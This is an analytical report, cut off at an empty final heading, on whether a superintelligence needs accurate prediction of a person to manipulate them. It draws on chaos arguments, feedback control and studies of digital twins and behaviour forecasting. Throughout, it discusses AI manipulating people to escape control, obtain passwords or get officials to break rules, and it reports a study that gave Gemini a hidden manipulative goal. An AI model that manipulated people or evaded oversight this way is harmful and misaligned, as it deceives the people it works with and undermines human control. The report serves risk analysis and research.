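# Does a superintelligence need accurate prediction of a person to manipulate that person reliably?

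## What do reliable manipulation and accurate prediction mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, including persuasion. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have long suggested that it could talk a person into almost anything, such as handing over a password or switching off a safeguard. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how well anyone can predict an individual. Human unpredictability makes people hard to manipulate if a manipulator has to know in advance what its target will say and do, but it protects them much less than it seems to if the manipulator can succeed without that knowledge.

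*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he knows of no single standard definition. He defines it as a system better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. The choice between these definitions matters little for the manipulation of one person. Both rank the AI against humans, and neither gives a success rate. The best poker player still loses many hands because of luck, while the best chess program beats every human. Whether persuasion is closer to poker or to chess depends on what people are like, which a definition of superintelligence cannot settle.

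### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Steering a person means bringing them, by any means, to a belief or an act that someone else chose in advance. A doctor who shows a patient trial results to get her to take a drug is steering her, and so is a blackmailer who threatens his victim. Manipulation is narrower. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, substantively revised March 2026) places it between rational persuasion and coercion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as supplying facts, reasons and evidence, and as succeeding only if these withstand the person's own scrutiny. Kiener's *Coercion* describes coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does.

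Philosophers disagree about what lies in between. The encyclopedia's running example is Irving, who has failed to give Tonya good reasons for doing what he wants and turns to other tactics: he exaggerates the benefits, makes her feel guilty, nags, or leads her to doubt her own judgment. One account holds that such tactics bypass her reason. On a strict reading, this covers only influences like subliminal advertising (if it worked as popularly believed) and excludes all of Irving's tactics. On a looser reading, any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, even dressing up for a job interview. A second account treats manipulation as trickery. It covers Iago, who plants false suspicions in Othello, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone and conceals nothing. A third account treats manipulation as pressure. It covers a physician who lets a patient see that she will be upset if the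 patient refuses a drug, so that the patient gives in without being convinced, but it doesn't cover Iago.

In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as trying to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. This report similarly uses the word for influence that works by trickery, pressure or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving the person good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this kind of definition doesn't explain what the forms have in common, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reports no consensus definition. This matters little here, because we can ask whether the tactics work and what a manipulator must know to use them without settling what they have in common.

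Some algorithms are borderline cases of manipulation. Suppose an algorithm tries out different content, notifications and page layouts on a website's users and keeps whichever versions increase some chosen behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. It may well settle on influences that anyone would call manipulative if a human had picked them, yet it has no human-like intentions. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation doesn't need intent. Others say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to a designer who took too little care. If the test is how the influence works, the algorithm manipulates whenever the version it keeps relies on trickery or on a weakness. The algorithm also needs no theory of the people it influences, because it can choose between versions by counting how often each one worked.

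Experiments seldom isolate manipulation from the rest of steering, so evidence that an AI changed people's minds is evidence of steering but only sometimes of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in two conditions. In one, they told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. They called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant who changes her mind may have responded to the manipulative parts of a conversation or to the informative ones. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded.

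### What "reliably" leaves out

A claim that an AI can reliably manipulate people is incomplete unless it specifies which people, which beliefs or actions, what success rate, and how much time the AI has. Changing any one of these can make a bold claim unremarkable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for tracking catastrophic risks from the company's models, is a careful document that still leaves parts of reliable manipulation undefined. It graded persuasive ability on four levels. A model at the lowest level was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A "medium" model matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical person. A "high" model was as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country. A "critical" model could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief contrary to their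 natural interest. This last definition specifies the people and, roughly, the acts, but sets no limit on time or the number of attempts. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* later moved persuasion risks out of the framework, to be handled through OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change in April 2025.

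| | A strong claim | A weak claim | OpenAI's "critical" level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which people | Any person | Some people | Almost anyone |
| Which beliefs or acts | Any act | Some acts | Acts on a belief contrary to the person's interest |
| Success rate | Nearly always | Often | Not given |
| Time | One conversation | Months | Not given |

The strong claim requires so much more than the weak one that proving the weak claim gives little support to the strong one. A swindler who talks a few lonely people out of their savings each year satisfies the weak claim. The strong claim fails if even one recognisable group of people regularly resists, or if there is even one kind of act that most people will not be talked into in an evening.

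Measurements involve the same four quantities. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model for at least five exchanges or turned over fixed information cards, and rated the belief again. The researchers then tested whether participants would commit to an action in principle and whether they would commit money. Results differed between the three subjects and between the countries, so a success rate from one setting does not carry over to another. The researchers were right to measure acts separately from beliefs, since a person may come to agree that an investment is sound and still not put money into it.

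An average can hide the success rate. Suppose an AI moves people by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale. It may have moved everyone by 10 points, which might not have changed anyone's decision. Or it may have completely converted one person in ten, moving them from one end of the scale to the other, and had no effect on the rest.

### Four kinds of knowledge about a person

The term "accurate prediction" is just as loose. A swindler who wants a retired teacher to put his savings into a fraudulent fund might know at least four different things about him.

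She might have a path forecast, a prediction of what he will say or do at each step. For example, she might predict that he will ask about fees, then mention his daughter, then go quiet for two days, then ring back. She might have a forecast of his response to one message, such as a 70% chance that he will call if she tells him the offer closes tonight. She might have only local response knowledge, meaning she knows roughly which way he will move if she pushes a little now. For example, she might know that he relaxes when they talk about his old school and stiffens when she mentions money. Or she might have an outcome forecast, a prediction of where he will end up, made without predicting the steps. For example, she might expect him to pay eventually but have no idea how the conversation will get there.

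Path forecasts are the most demanding, because errors accumulate. If the swindler has an 80% chance of predicting each of his replies, given that she got the earlier ones right, her chance of predicting ten in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Errors don't accumulate this way with local response knowledge, because it concerns only the next small push and she can update it after each reply.

A forecast can be accurate without being certain. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the site that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the standard way to grade a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Scores are zero or below, and closer to zero is better. If the teacher returns calls eight times in ten, a forecaster who always gives 80% averages about −0.50 (using natural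 logarithms). One who always gives 95% averages about −0.64, and one who claims certainty scores minus infinity the first time the teacher doesn't call back. Forecasters therefore get the best available score by stating their uncertainty accurately, but that score may still be poor. If a person's replies split evenly and nothing observable tells the cases apart, 50% is the best possible forecast, and it doesn't help in planning the next step. Greater intelligence brings a forecaster closer to the best score that the evidence allows, but improving on that score requires more evidence.

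An outcome forecast can be very accurate even when the path to that outcome is unpredictable. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Stockfish, a chess program that reaches checkmate however clever its human opponent's moves are. A spectator can be nearly certain that Stockfish will win without being able to predict how the game will go. Stockfish does not have to guess which move the human will choose, but it does rely on knowing exactly how every possible move would change the board. Nobody has such knowledge of a conversation, so the chess example shows only that accurate outcome forecasts don't always require accurate path forecasts.

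An outcome forecast sometimes requires hardly any psychology. In another of Rudinow's examples, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist on duty sees through him but admits him anyway, because the hospital's rules require her to when the police request it. He needs to know the rules to predict that she will admit him, but her character, mood and opinion of him make no difference.

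### Open and closed loops

Engineers say a controller runs in open loop if it follows a plan fixed in advance, regardless of its effects. It runs in closed loop, or uses feedback, if it chooses each action after observing the effect of the last one.

Heating a room to 20 degrees illustrates the difference. A timer that runs the boiler from six until nine each morning works in open loop. To hit 20 degrees, the householder would have to forecast the weather, the number of guests and whether somebody will leave a window open, and then set the timer to suit. A thermostat works without these forecasts. It measures the temperature and turns the heating on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. It responds in the same way to a cold front, an open window or a crowd of guests, because it uses only the temperature reading. The room stays close to 20 degrees, with small fluctuations.

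A thermostat needs a roughly correct reading and a boiler strong enough for the coldest night. It must also change the temperature in the right direction, since a thermostat wired backwards would keep heating a room that is already too hot. This requirement is the counterpart of local response knowledge. As in chess, the outcome can be predicted without predicting the path. Anyone who knows that the thermostat works can predict that the room will be at about 20 degrees this evening without knowing at which minutes the boiler will fire.

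A letter or a television advertisement is open-loop persuasion because its author fixes the words before anybody reacts. A conversation can be closed-loop because each remark can depend on the previous reply. The website algorithm also uses a closed loop, with feedback from thousands of users. Unlike a room, a person can remember earlier attempts at influence, can notice that somebody is adjusting them, and can leave. Working out how much of the thermostat's advantage remains with people requires control theory, the mathematics of feedback.

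### Three positions

The strong steering claim is that a superintelligence could bring any individual to nearly any belief or act, nearly always and within a short time. The objection from unpredictability is that nobody, however intelligent, can forecast an individual well enough for such control. This objection applies to individuals the limits on forecasting that *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* finds in the work of two sceptics, Anderson and Lawrence. The reply from feedback is that a manipulator who watches and adjusts during the interaction needs mainly local response knowledge, and so may still be able to steer a person whose path nobody can forecast.

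## Why do some expect a superintelligence to steer anyone, and why do others doubt it?

People who expect a superintelligence to be able to steer anyone usually argue that intelligence leads to social skill, which leads to control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described several "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists social manipulation among them, as a means of escaping human control. An AI need not start with this power, because strong skills in AI research might let it build social skills for itself.

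However, Bostrom's argument does not require that a superintelligence be able to steer every person. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* lists the argument's premises, one of which is that a superintelligence could gain control of everything on earth, including people, by "cognitive and physical means". An AI with physical means could satisfy that premise even if it could never persuade some people.

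Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity as easily as modern chess programs defeat the best human players. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* objects that those programs are specialised for chess, and that the book never defines the "mental tasks" at which a superintelligence would outperform everyone. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves open, among other questions, whether an AI with goals opposed to ours would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

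Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives a more detailed argument that an AI could far exceed human experts. Sotala divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. A firefighter uses pattern recognition to see at once that a fire is an ordinary garage fire, and mental simulation to work out whether a rescue harness would put dangerous force on someone's body. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. He cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which participants estimated the probability of events such as Robert Mugabe losing the presidency of Zimbabwe. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. After one year, the best forecasters scored 0.25, about what someone would get by always giving 65% to the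 outcome that occurred, while the others scored 0.37. After two years, the best forecasters scored 0.07, which is about what always giving 81% would get. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, so ordinary human forecasting leaves room for improvement.

There may be less room to improve on human forecasts when predicting one person. Sotala reproduces Shanteau's 1992 list of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well. Those who perform badly include clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and court judges, many of whom have to judge what an individual will do. Shanteau attributes much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether she was right, while other experts may never find out. An AI that talked with millions of people and saw what they did next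 would have much better feedback than a parole officer, but it could learn only the regularities that exist. Kahneman and Klein, two psychologists whose work Sotala draws on, class poker as a domain in which skill helps but much uncertainty remains, and conversation may be another such domain.

### Foreseeing the win without the moves

Yudkowsky made the same point as the Stockfish example much earlier, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, so his belief that Kasparov is the better player amounts to the high probability he gives to Kasparov winning. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict which way her friend will turn at each junction, but she can predict that they will reach the airport. To predict this, she needs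 to believe that he wants to get her there, plans well enough, and knows the city.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that a superintelligence can't be dangerous unless we can describe its plan, but a weaker answer to the objection that people are unpredictable. The passenger doesn't know what the driver will do, but the driver knows the roads. Doubters argue that a manipulator would not know its target that well.

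Chess also favours the stronger player in ways that conversation may not. Both players know the rules and see the whole board, whereas a persuader sees only what the other person says and does. Skill also wins only when a win is possible. The best chess program can't beat a beginner if it has only a king left, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Similarly, there may be things that no series of remarks would get a particular person to do. The strong steering claim requires that some series of remarks would work for nearly every person and nearly every act, and the success of chess programs is no evidence of that.

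Some readers objected that outcomes can be predictable when nothing is steering. One wrote that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom whatever path it takes, yet nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, similarly wrote that about half of a long run of coin tosses will be heads, although nobody can predict any one toss. Another reader replied that we recognise a control system, such as a thermostat, by seeing the same result while circumstances and actions vary. That reader admitted to knowing almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, and expected him to win because of his record of beating ordinary masters. We have no such record for a superintelligence, so we would need some other reason to be confident that it would win.

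### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, that some predictions are beyond any intelligence. Small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even much better measurement extends predictions only a little. A reply to arguments of this kind, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, quotes an estimate that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. At that rate, measuring the position a million times more precisely would let us predict fewer than nine additional collisions, since 5^9 is almost two million. Some uncertainty also can't be removed, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure anything.

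Heninger and Johnson apply this to brains, where single neurons and small networks behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. Whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic is an open question, but they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, they argue, a superintelligence would find it harder to "hack" a person and gain precise, long-term control.

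A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), describes the method of manipulation that this argument most undermines. An AI might build a working copy of someone's brain, try out many remarks on the copy, and use whichever worked best. Chaos between neurons typically makes detailed forecasts useless in less than a second, so where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon stop matching the original. This is a strong objection to the view, put forward by one reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would simply run a perfect simulation.

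Chaos in the brain is a much weaker objection to manipulation in general. Even if nobody can simulate a woman's neurons for two seconds, she will probably still go to work on Monday. AI Impacts grants that people are often predictable, and suggests that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at those times, or that the chaos may have stable statistics, as climate does even when the weather can't be forecast. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument would prove too much, because humans also live among chaotic systems and still carry out plans. The doubters have not shown that a manipulator needs the particular predictions that chaos rules out. Heninger and Johnson say only that prediction makes manipulation easier, which is compatible with a superintelligence being very good at manipulation.

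### The reply from feedback

Readers made this point in the comments when *Superintelligence is not omniscience* appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. One of them took up the essay's own example of pinball, and argued that an expert player keeps the ball in parts of the machine where she can still act on it, avoiding the more chaotic parts, rather than calculating its whole path. The same commenter wrote that intelligence is "not about being a brain in a vat and predicting things".

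AI Impacts had already conceded part of this on its page about safety arguments. It wrote that an AI could beat humans at pinball by reacting faster or by hitting the ball away from the most chaotic areas. It also wrote that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, provided they adjust daily as new uncertainty builds up.

Another commenter went further and proposed calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", because someone who knows how such a system works and what state it is in can change its course greatly with a tiny push. A third replied that anyone who knew that much could also predict the system, and that no agent can control more than it can predict. The answer was that this overlooks the effect of repeated pushes. With any given precision of measurement, someone who only watches a chaotic system can predict it a fixed distance ahead, but someone who can keep nudging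 it can control it indefinitely with some finite precision.

Both commenters are partly right. Feedback shortens the period that a prediction has to cover, but someone who nudges a system must still predict what the next nudge will do. For a person, local response knowledge provides this short prediction. The feedback reply doesn't prove that people respond to small pushes regularly enough for anyone to have this knowledge, or that the pushes available in a conversation are strong enough to matter. One commenter thought this obvious, since human manipulators succeed all the time. They do succeed with some people, which supports the weak claim about manipulation but not the strong one.

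The best reply in the exchange is that a manipulator's influence may not last once contact ends. One commenter wrote that if a system is chaotic, "losing connection with it means it will stop doing what ...". If a manipulator has to keep intervening because the person's mind keeps drifting, a retreat into nature would be enough to clear the influence. The commenter added that this assumes the manipulator can't bring the person into an attractor, a state that a system returns to by itself after a disturbance. A new circle of friends who all share the new belief might act as an attractor.

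How much losing contact with a manipulator protects someone also depends on what the manipulator wants. A month away may undo its work if it wants her to hold a belief for years, but time away won't take back a password she has already given it.

The same commenter pointed out that others besides the manipulator may also use feedback. Someone with a tighter feedback loop can correct a disturbance with much less intelligence than it took to cause it. A husband who sees his wife every evening may notice that she has begun to talk oddly about money, and may put more effort into countering the manipulation than a distant manipulator can put into it. This protection is weaker if she has the AI with her on her phone all day while her husband is at work.

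### Are people hard to persuade?

Other doubters argue that people are good at resisting influence. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that human communication could survive only if listeners usually gained from it. If speakers had regularly misled them, listeners would have evolved to stop paying attention. He concludes that humans have "open vigilance", meaning that we compare what we hear with what we already believe, weigh the reasons offered, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means us well. When people are too tired or confused to do this properly, he expects them to fall back on their existing views rather than become gullible. He finds that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns mostly fail when they contradict what people already think, and that demagogues tend to follow public opinion more than they lead it.

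Mercier's evidence is a good reason to doubt stories in which a clever speech gives the speaker control of a crowd. But most of it comes from human persuaders, and much of it from messages that were the same for everyone and couldn't be adapted to answer objections. Open vigilance also leads people to accept good reasons and trust reliable informants, as they must to learn from one another. An AI that gave someone excellent advice on her taxes, her health and her children for a year would have earned her trust by the tests Mercier describes, and could then abuse it. His argument doesn't prove that defences which work against other people would also work against something much more capable.

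A related argument holds that evolution has already brought human persuasion close to its limit. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, reasoned that skill at persuasion has long affected how many children people have, while skill at mathematics hardly has, so AI should surpass humans at mathematics long before persuasion. Resistance to persuasion should have improved under the same pressure. The commenter was not fully convinced, since language models already wrote good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and persuasive comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Another reader thought the Reddit example was weak evidence, because people who post there expect reasoned debate to change their minds.

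The evolutionary argument is plausible as a claim about which skills AI would acquire first, but it is weak evidence about how good a persuader could be. Natural selection favours people who persuade slightly better than their rivals, which need not lead to the best possible persuader, and the skill it produces is limited by what human brains can do. Bird flight has also evolved for more than a hundred million years, yet aircraft fly faster than any bird.

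Another reason for doubt is that intelligence may not bring much influence. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with long time horizons. AI Impacts, discussing their work, suggests that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, that partly trade off against intelligence. If so, we can learn little from the data about a superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition would far exceed humans in social skills as well.

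### Would a slight advantage be enough?

In 2025 and 2026, forum users also debated whether an AI would need to be vastly better than humans at persuasion to be dangerous. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a conversation with a friend who thought it would be very hard for anyone to gain unusual power over others, because people, unlike software, notice new tricks and adapt. The post replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained enormous power with human abilities. It argues that an AI could do the same through human allies, by waiting for a crisis, backing several candidates at once and dropping those who made no progress.

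That argument about gaining power works because the AI can choose whom to approach, so it doesn't show that the AI could steer a person picked out in advance. The post comes closer when it names the heads of leading AI companies as early targets and predicts that they would be unusually easy to win over because they already expect AI to turn out well. But it gives no evidence that sharing an AI's optimism would make a chief executive do what the AI wanted.

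One commenter thought that persuasion mostly consists of working out what someone wants and fears. An AI could then simulate the person and test arguments on the simulation, or learn which arguments work on which types of people. Chaos is a much bigger problem for simulation than for the second method, which needs only statistics. Another commenter doubted that persuasion depends mainly on arguments. Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games, and Daryl Davis, who persuaded members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave, seems to have done more than give them good reasons. A further comment described the pursuit of power over others as a zero-sum game, in which people with access to the same AI would compete for influence.

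An AI's chance of success depends heavily on whether it needs one particular person or can try many. Suppose the best human persuader would get a reluctant official to break a rule one time in ten, and a slightly better AI would succeed one time in eight. If each approached a hundred such officials, the AI could expect to persuade twelve or thirteen and the human ten. If the AI needed one particular official, it would still have a seven in eight chance of failing.

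## How well can one person's behaviour be forecast?

The success of an open-loop plan, such as a posted letter or a fully scripted conversation, depends on how accurately the manipulator forecasts the target's behaviour. Researchers have tested forecasts of individuals over periods from the next remark in a conversation to six years.

### Life outcomes six years ahead

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether rich data make individual lives predictable. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict the same six outcomes from the same data. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. They included 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine through psychological tests, home visits, and interviews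 with parents, teachers and children. The teams had to predict the child's grades and perseverance at 15, whether the household had faced eviction or material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or joined a training scheme. The organisers gave the teams the age-15 results for half the families to build their models, then scored the final predictions on families whose results no team had seen.

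The score was R², which compares a set of predictions with simply predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of predicting the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, the typical error shrinks by less than these scores suggest. It is only about 11% smaller than with guessing the average when R² is 0.2 (√0.8 ≈ 0.89), and less than 3% smaller when R² is 0.05. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. It used the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education, plus a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine.

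The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. They all did well on ordinary families and badly on unusual ones, such as those whose children had very high or very low grades. This is a problem for a manipulator, who usually wants someone to do something unusual. However, Salganik and colleagues caution that they measured predictability in only one setting, and that it probably varies with the outcome, the data and the length of time. The teams were predicting six years ahead, while a swindler who sends a letter needs to predict the response only days ahead.

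### Simulations of named people

A closer test is whether a model can predict how a particular person will answer a question now. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer speak for about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate that person. They compared the model's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with the person's own answers, leaving out questions that overlapped with the interview. Participants took the survey again two weeks later, so the researchers could also measure how consistently people answered.

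Early reports of this work gave relative scores, which divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists scores of 0.83 for simulations built from interviews and 0.74 for simulations built only from demographic facts, such as age and sex. In a 2026 revision using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, the interview-based simulations matched 69.4% of people's answers, while people matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. The relative score is therefore about 0.87, although the simulations got nearly a third of the answers wrong.

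The raw figure is the one that matters for a fixed plan. If the retired teacher would have signed on Monday but won't on Friday, the swindler's letter fails, just as it would if she had misjudged him. A relative score adjusts for misses of this kind. It can also be high when the forecaster knows nothing about the person. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample was right 59.3% of the time, a relative score of about 75%.

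A forecaster can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose a woman answers yes to a question 80% of the time, at random. Two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. A model that predicts people's answers only as accurately as they repeat them may therefore still have room to improve.

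Adding people's other survey answers to the interviews raised accuracy to 72.8%. That is about two-thirds of the way from the accuracy of guessing the most common answer to the consistency of people's own answers, so the simulations captured a good deal about individuals. (Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.) But the gain was in predicting what people say about themselves and their views. The participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The two-hour interviews did not help to predict these choices about money, which a swindler would most want to know. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with the most data missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later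 differed by 0.21.

The simulations also reacted too strongly. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments on both the participants and their simulations. With the richest data, the simulated effects were typically about five times as large as the real ones, although experiments with larger effects on people also tended to have larger effects on the simulations. If this holds beyond these five experiments, a manipulator who tested two letters on simulated readers might pick the more effective one but greatly overestimate its effect.

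### Telling one person from another

The public dataset *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) let other researchers build simulations of this kind, often called digital twins. Toubia surveyed 2,058 US adults in four waves, asking 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other matters. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins built from these answers were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

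For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Most of the twins' apparent accuracy had little to do with the individual. The table shows these results beside those from the General Social Survey. The survey column counts exact matches. The closeness column is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so predicting 6 when someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

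| What the forecaster knew | General Social Survey: answers matched | New studies: closeness | New studies: correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 35% | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person (typical answers) | 59.3% | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Detailed personal data | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 |

In the new studies, twins based on over 500 answers from each person were just 0.002 closer than twins based on demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The last column shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 0 means the twins' answers don't distinguish between people, and 1 means they order people perfectly. The twins' correlation was about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues compare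 it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

Because people are often alike, a forecaster can be accurate on average without being able to tell them apart. If nine in ten retired teachers would throw away a letter about an investment fund, a forecaster who predicts that all of them will is right 90% of the time, but can't identify the ones worth writing to. Peng and colleagues show that forecasts can also get better at telling people apart without becoming more accurate on average. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Digital twins based on demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while twins with personal data might predict 3 and 5. Both pairs of predictions are off by one point on average, but only the second shows who feels less in control, which is enough to choose between the two people but not to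 know how either of them feels.

The two projects' results partly conflict on whether detailed data produce a copy of the individual. The twins in the new studies were closer to a generic model than to the people they were meant to copy. Park and colleagues found the reverse on the General Social Survey, where their best simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no version got a correlation above 0.232. The questions probably matter more, because the survey simulations were given the person's answers to other questions from the same survey, whereas the twins were tested on new material. A manipulator's letter is also new to its reader, so the weaker result is the better guide here. *Large Language Models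 as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that when models inferred people's personalities from their writing, the results were often close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though a limited one.

The twins were also too knowledgeable and too rational, which would be a particular problem for a manipulator because manipulation often works through a weakness. For example, the researchers tested for the default effect, the tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed no such effect in a new test, though they showed a strong one in a classic version of the experiment, which was probably in the underlying model's training data. A swindler who consulted such a twin might learn about well-documented human mistakes without learning which of them this teacher makes.

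### The next action and the next remark

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours in total, and trained a model to predict the sequence of actions each person would take next. A second model scored each predicted sequence from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person actually did. Only 17.1% of the sequences scored at least 0.5, rising to 26% among those the first model was most confident about. These results are respectable given that a person could do thousands of different things next, but a plan that relied on such forecasts would usually fail.

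Behaviour is easier to forecast in less detail. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), who filmed about 800 hours of one volunteer's life for *NextMe-800*, point out that describing behaviour in larger units covers the same stretch of time in fewer steps, so errors have less chance to build up. For example, it is easier to predict that someone will work this afternoon than to predict which message she will answer first, but a scripted conversation may depend on that detail.

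*Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to forecasting a conversation. The researchers collected over 1,000 hours of everyday speech from 14 people wearing smartwatches. A language model extracted patterns from each person's speech, such as a tendency to deflect challenges from authority figures but not from friends. The model then predicted the purpose of the person's next remark, such as deflecting or asking for information, rather than the exact words. A second model graded these predictions at 0.597 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.463 for predictions made without personal history. Predictions using another participant's patterns scored 0.460, so the improvement came from knowledge of the particular person.

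Even this result offers little to someone writing a script in advance, because the model was given the conversation up to the remark it was predicting. Samaradivakara and colleagues measured something closer to predicting a person's next reply than to forecasting the course of a whole conversation. A good prediction of what someone will say next also doesn't reveal what would change her mind, so it may not make persuasion more effective.

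### Twenty steps without a correction

Suppose a manipulator scripts a 20-step conversation, forecasts each response correctly 90% of the time, and fails if any forecast is wrong. The chance of success is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The manipulator would need about 96.6% accuracy at each step for a 50% chance of success, and about 99.5% for a 90% chance.

Now suppose the manipulator can see when a step has failed and try it again, so a miss only uses up a turn. Each step then takes 1/0.9 turns on average, so the 20 steps take about 22 turns instead of 20. The forecasts are no better than before, but a plan that nearly always failed now nearly always succeeds.

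Both calculations assume that every step is equally hard and that a miss doesn't make the next step harder. But a miss may make the person suspicious, in which case more misses are likely to follow. The second calculation also assumes that the person never leaves. If one in ten misses makes the person end the conversation for good, the chance of finishing all 20 steps falls to about 80%. If half of them do, it falls to about 34%.

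The 12% figure also understates how well some one-shot manipulators could do, because a sensible one would avoid long plans. A fake bank email that asks the reader to click a link needs only one correct forecast. A manipulator can also answer several likely objections in one letter without knowing which the reader will raise. Unpredictability protects people much better against plans that need many particular responses in a row than against a single well-chosen request.

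### What better models could change

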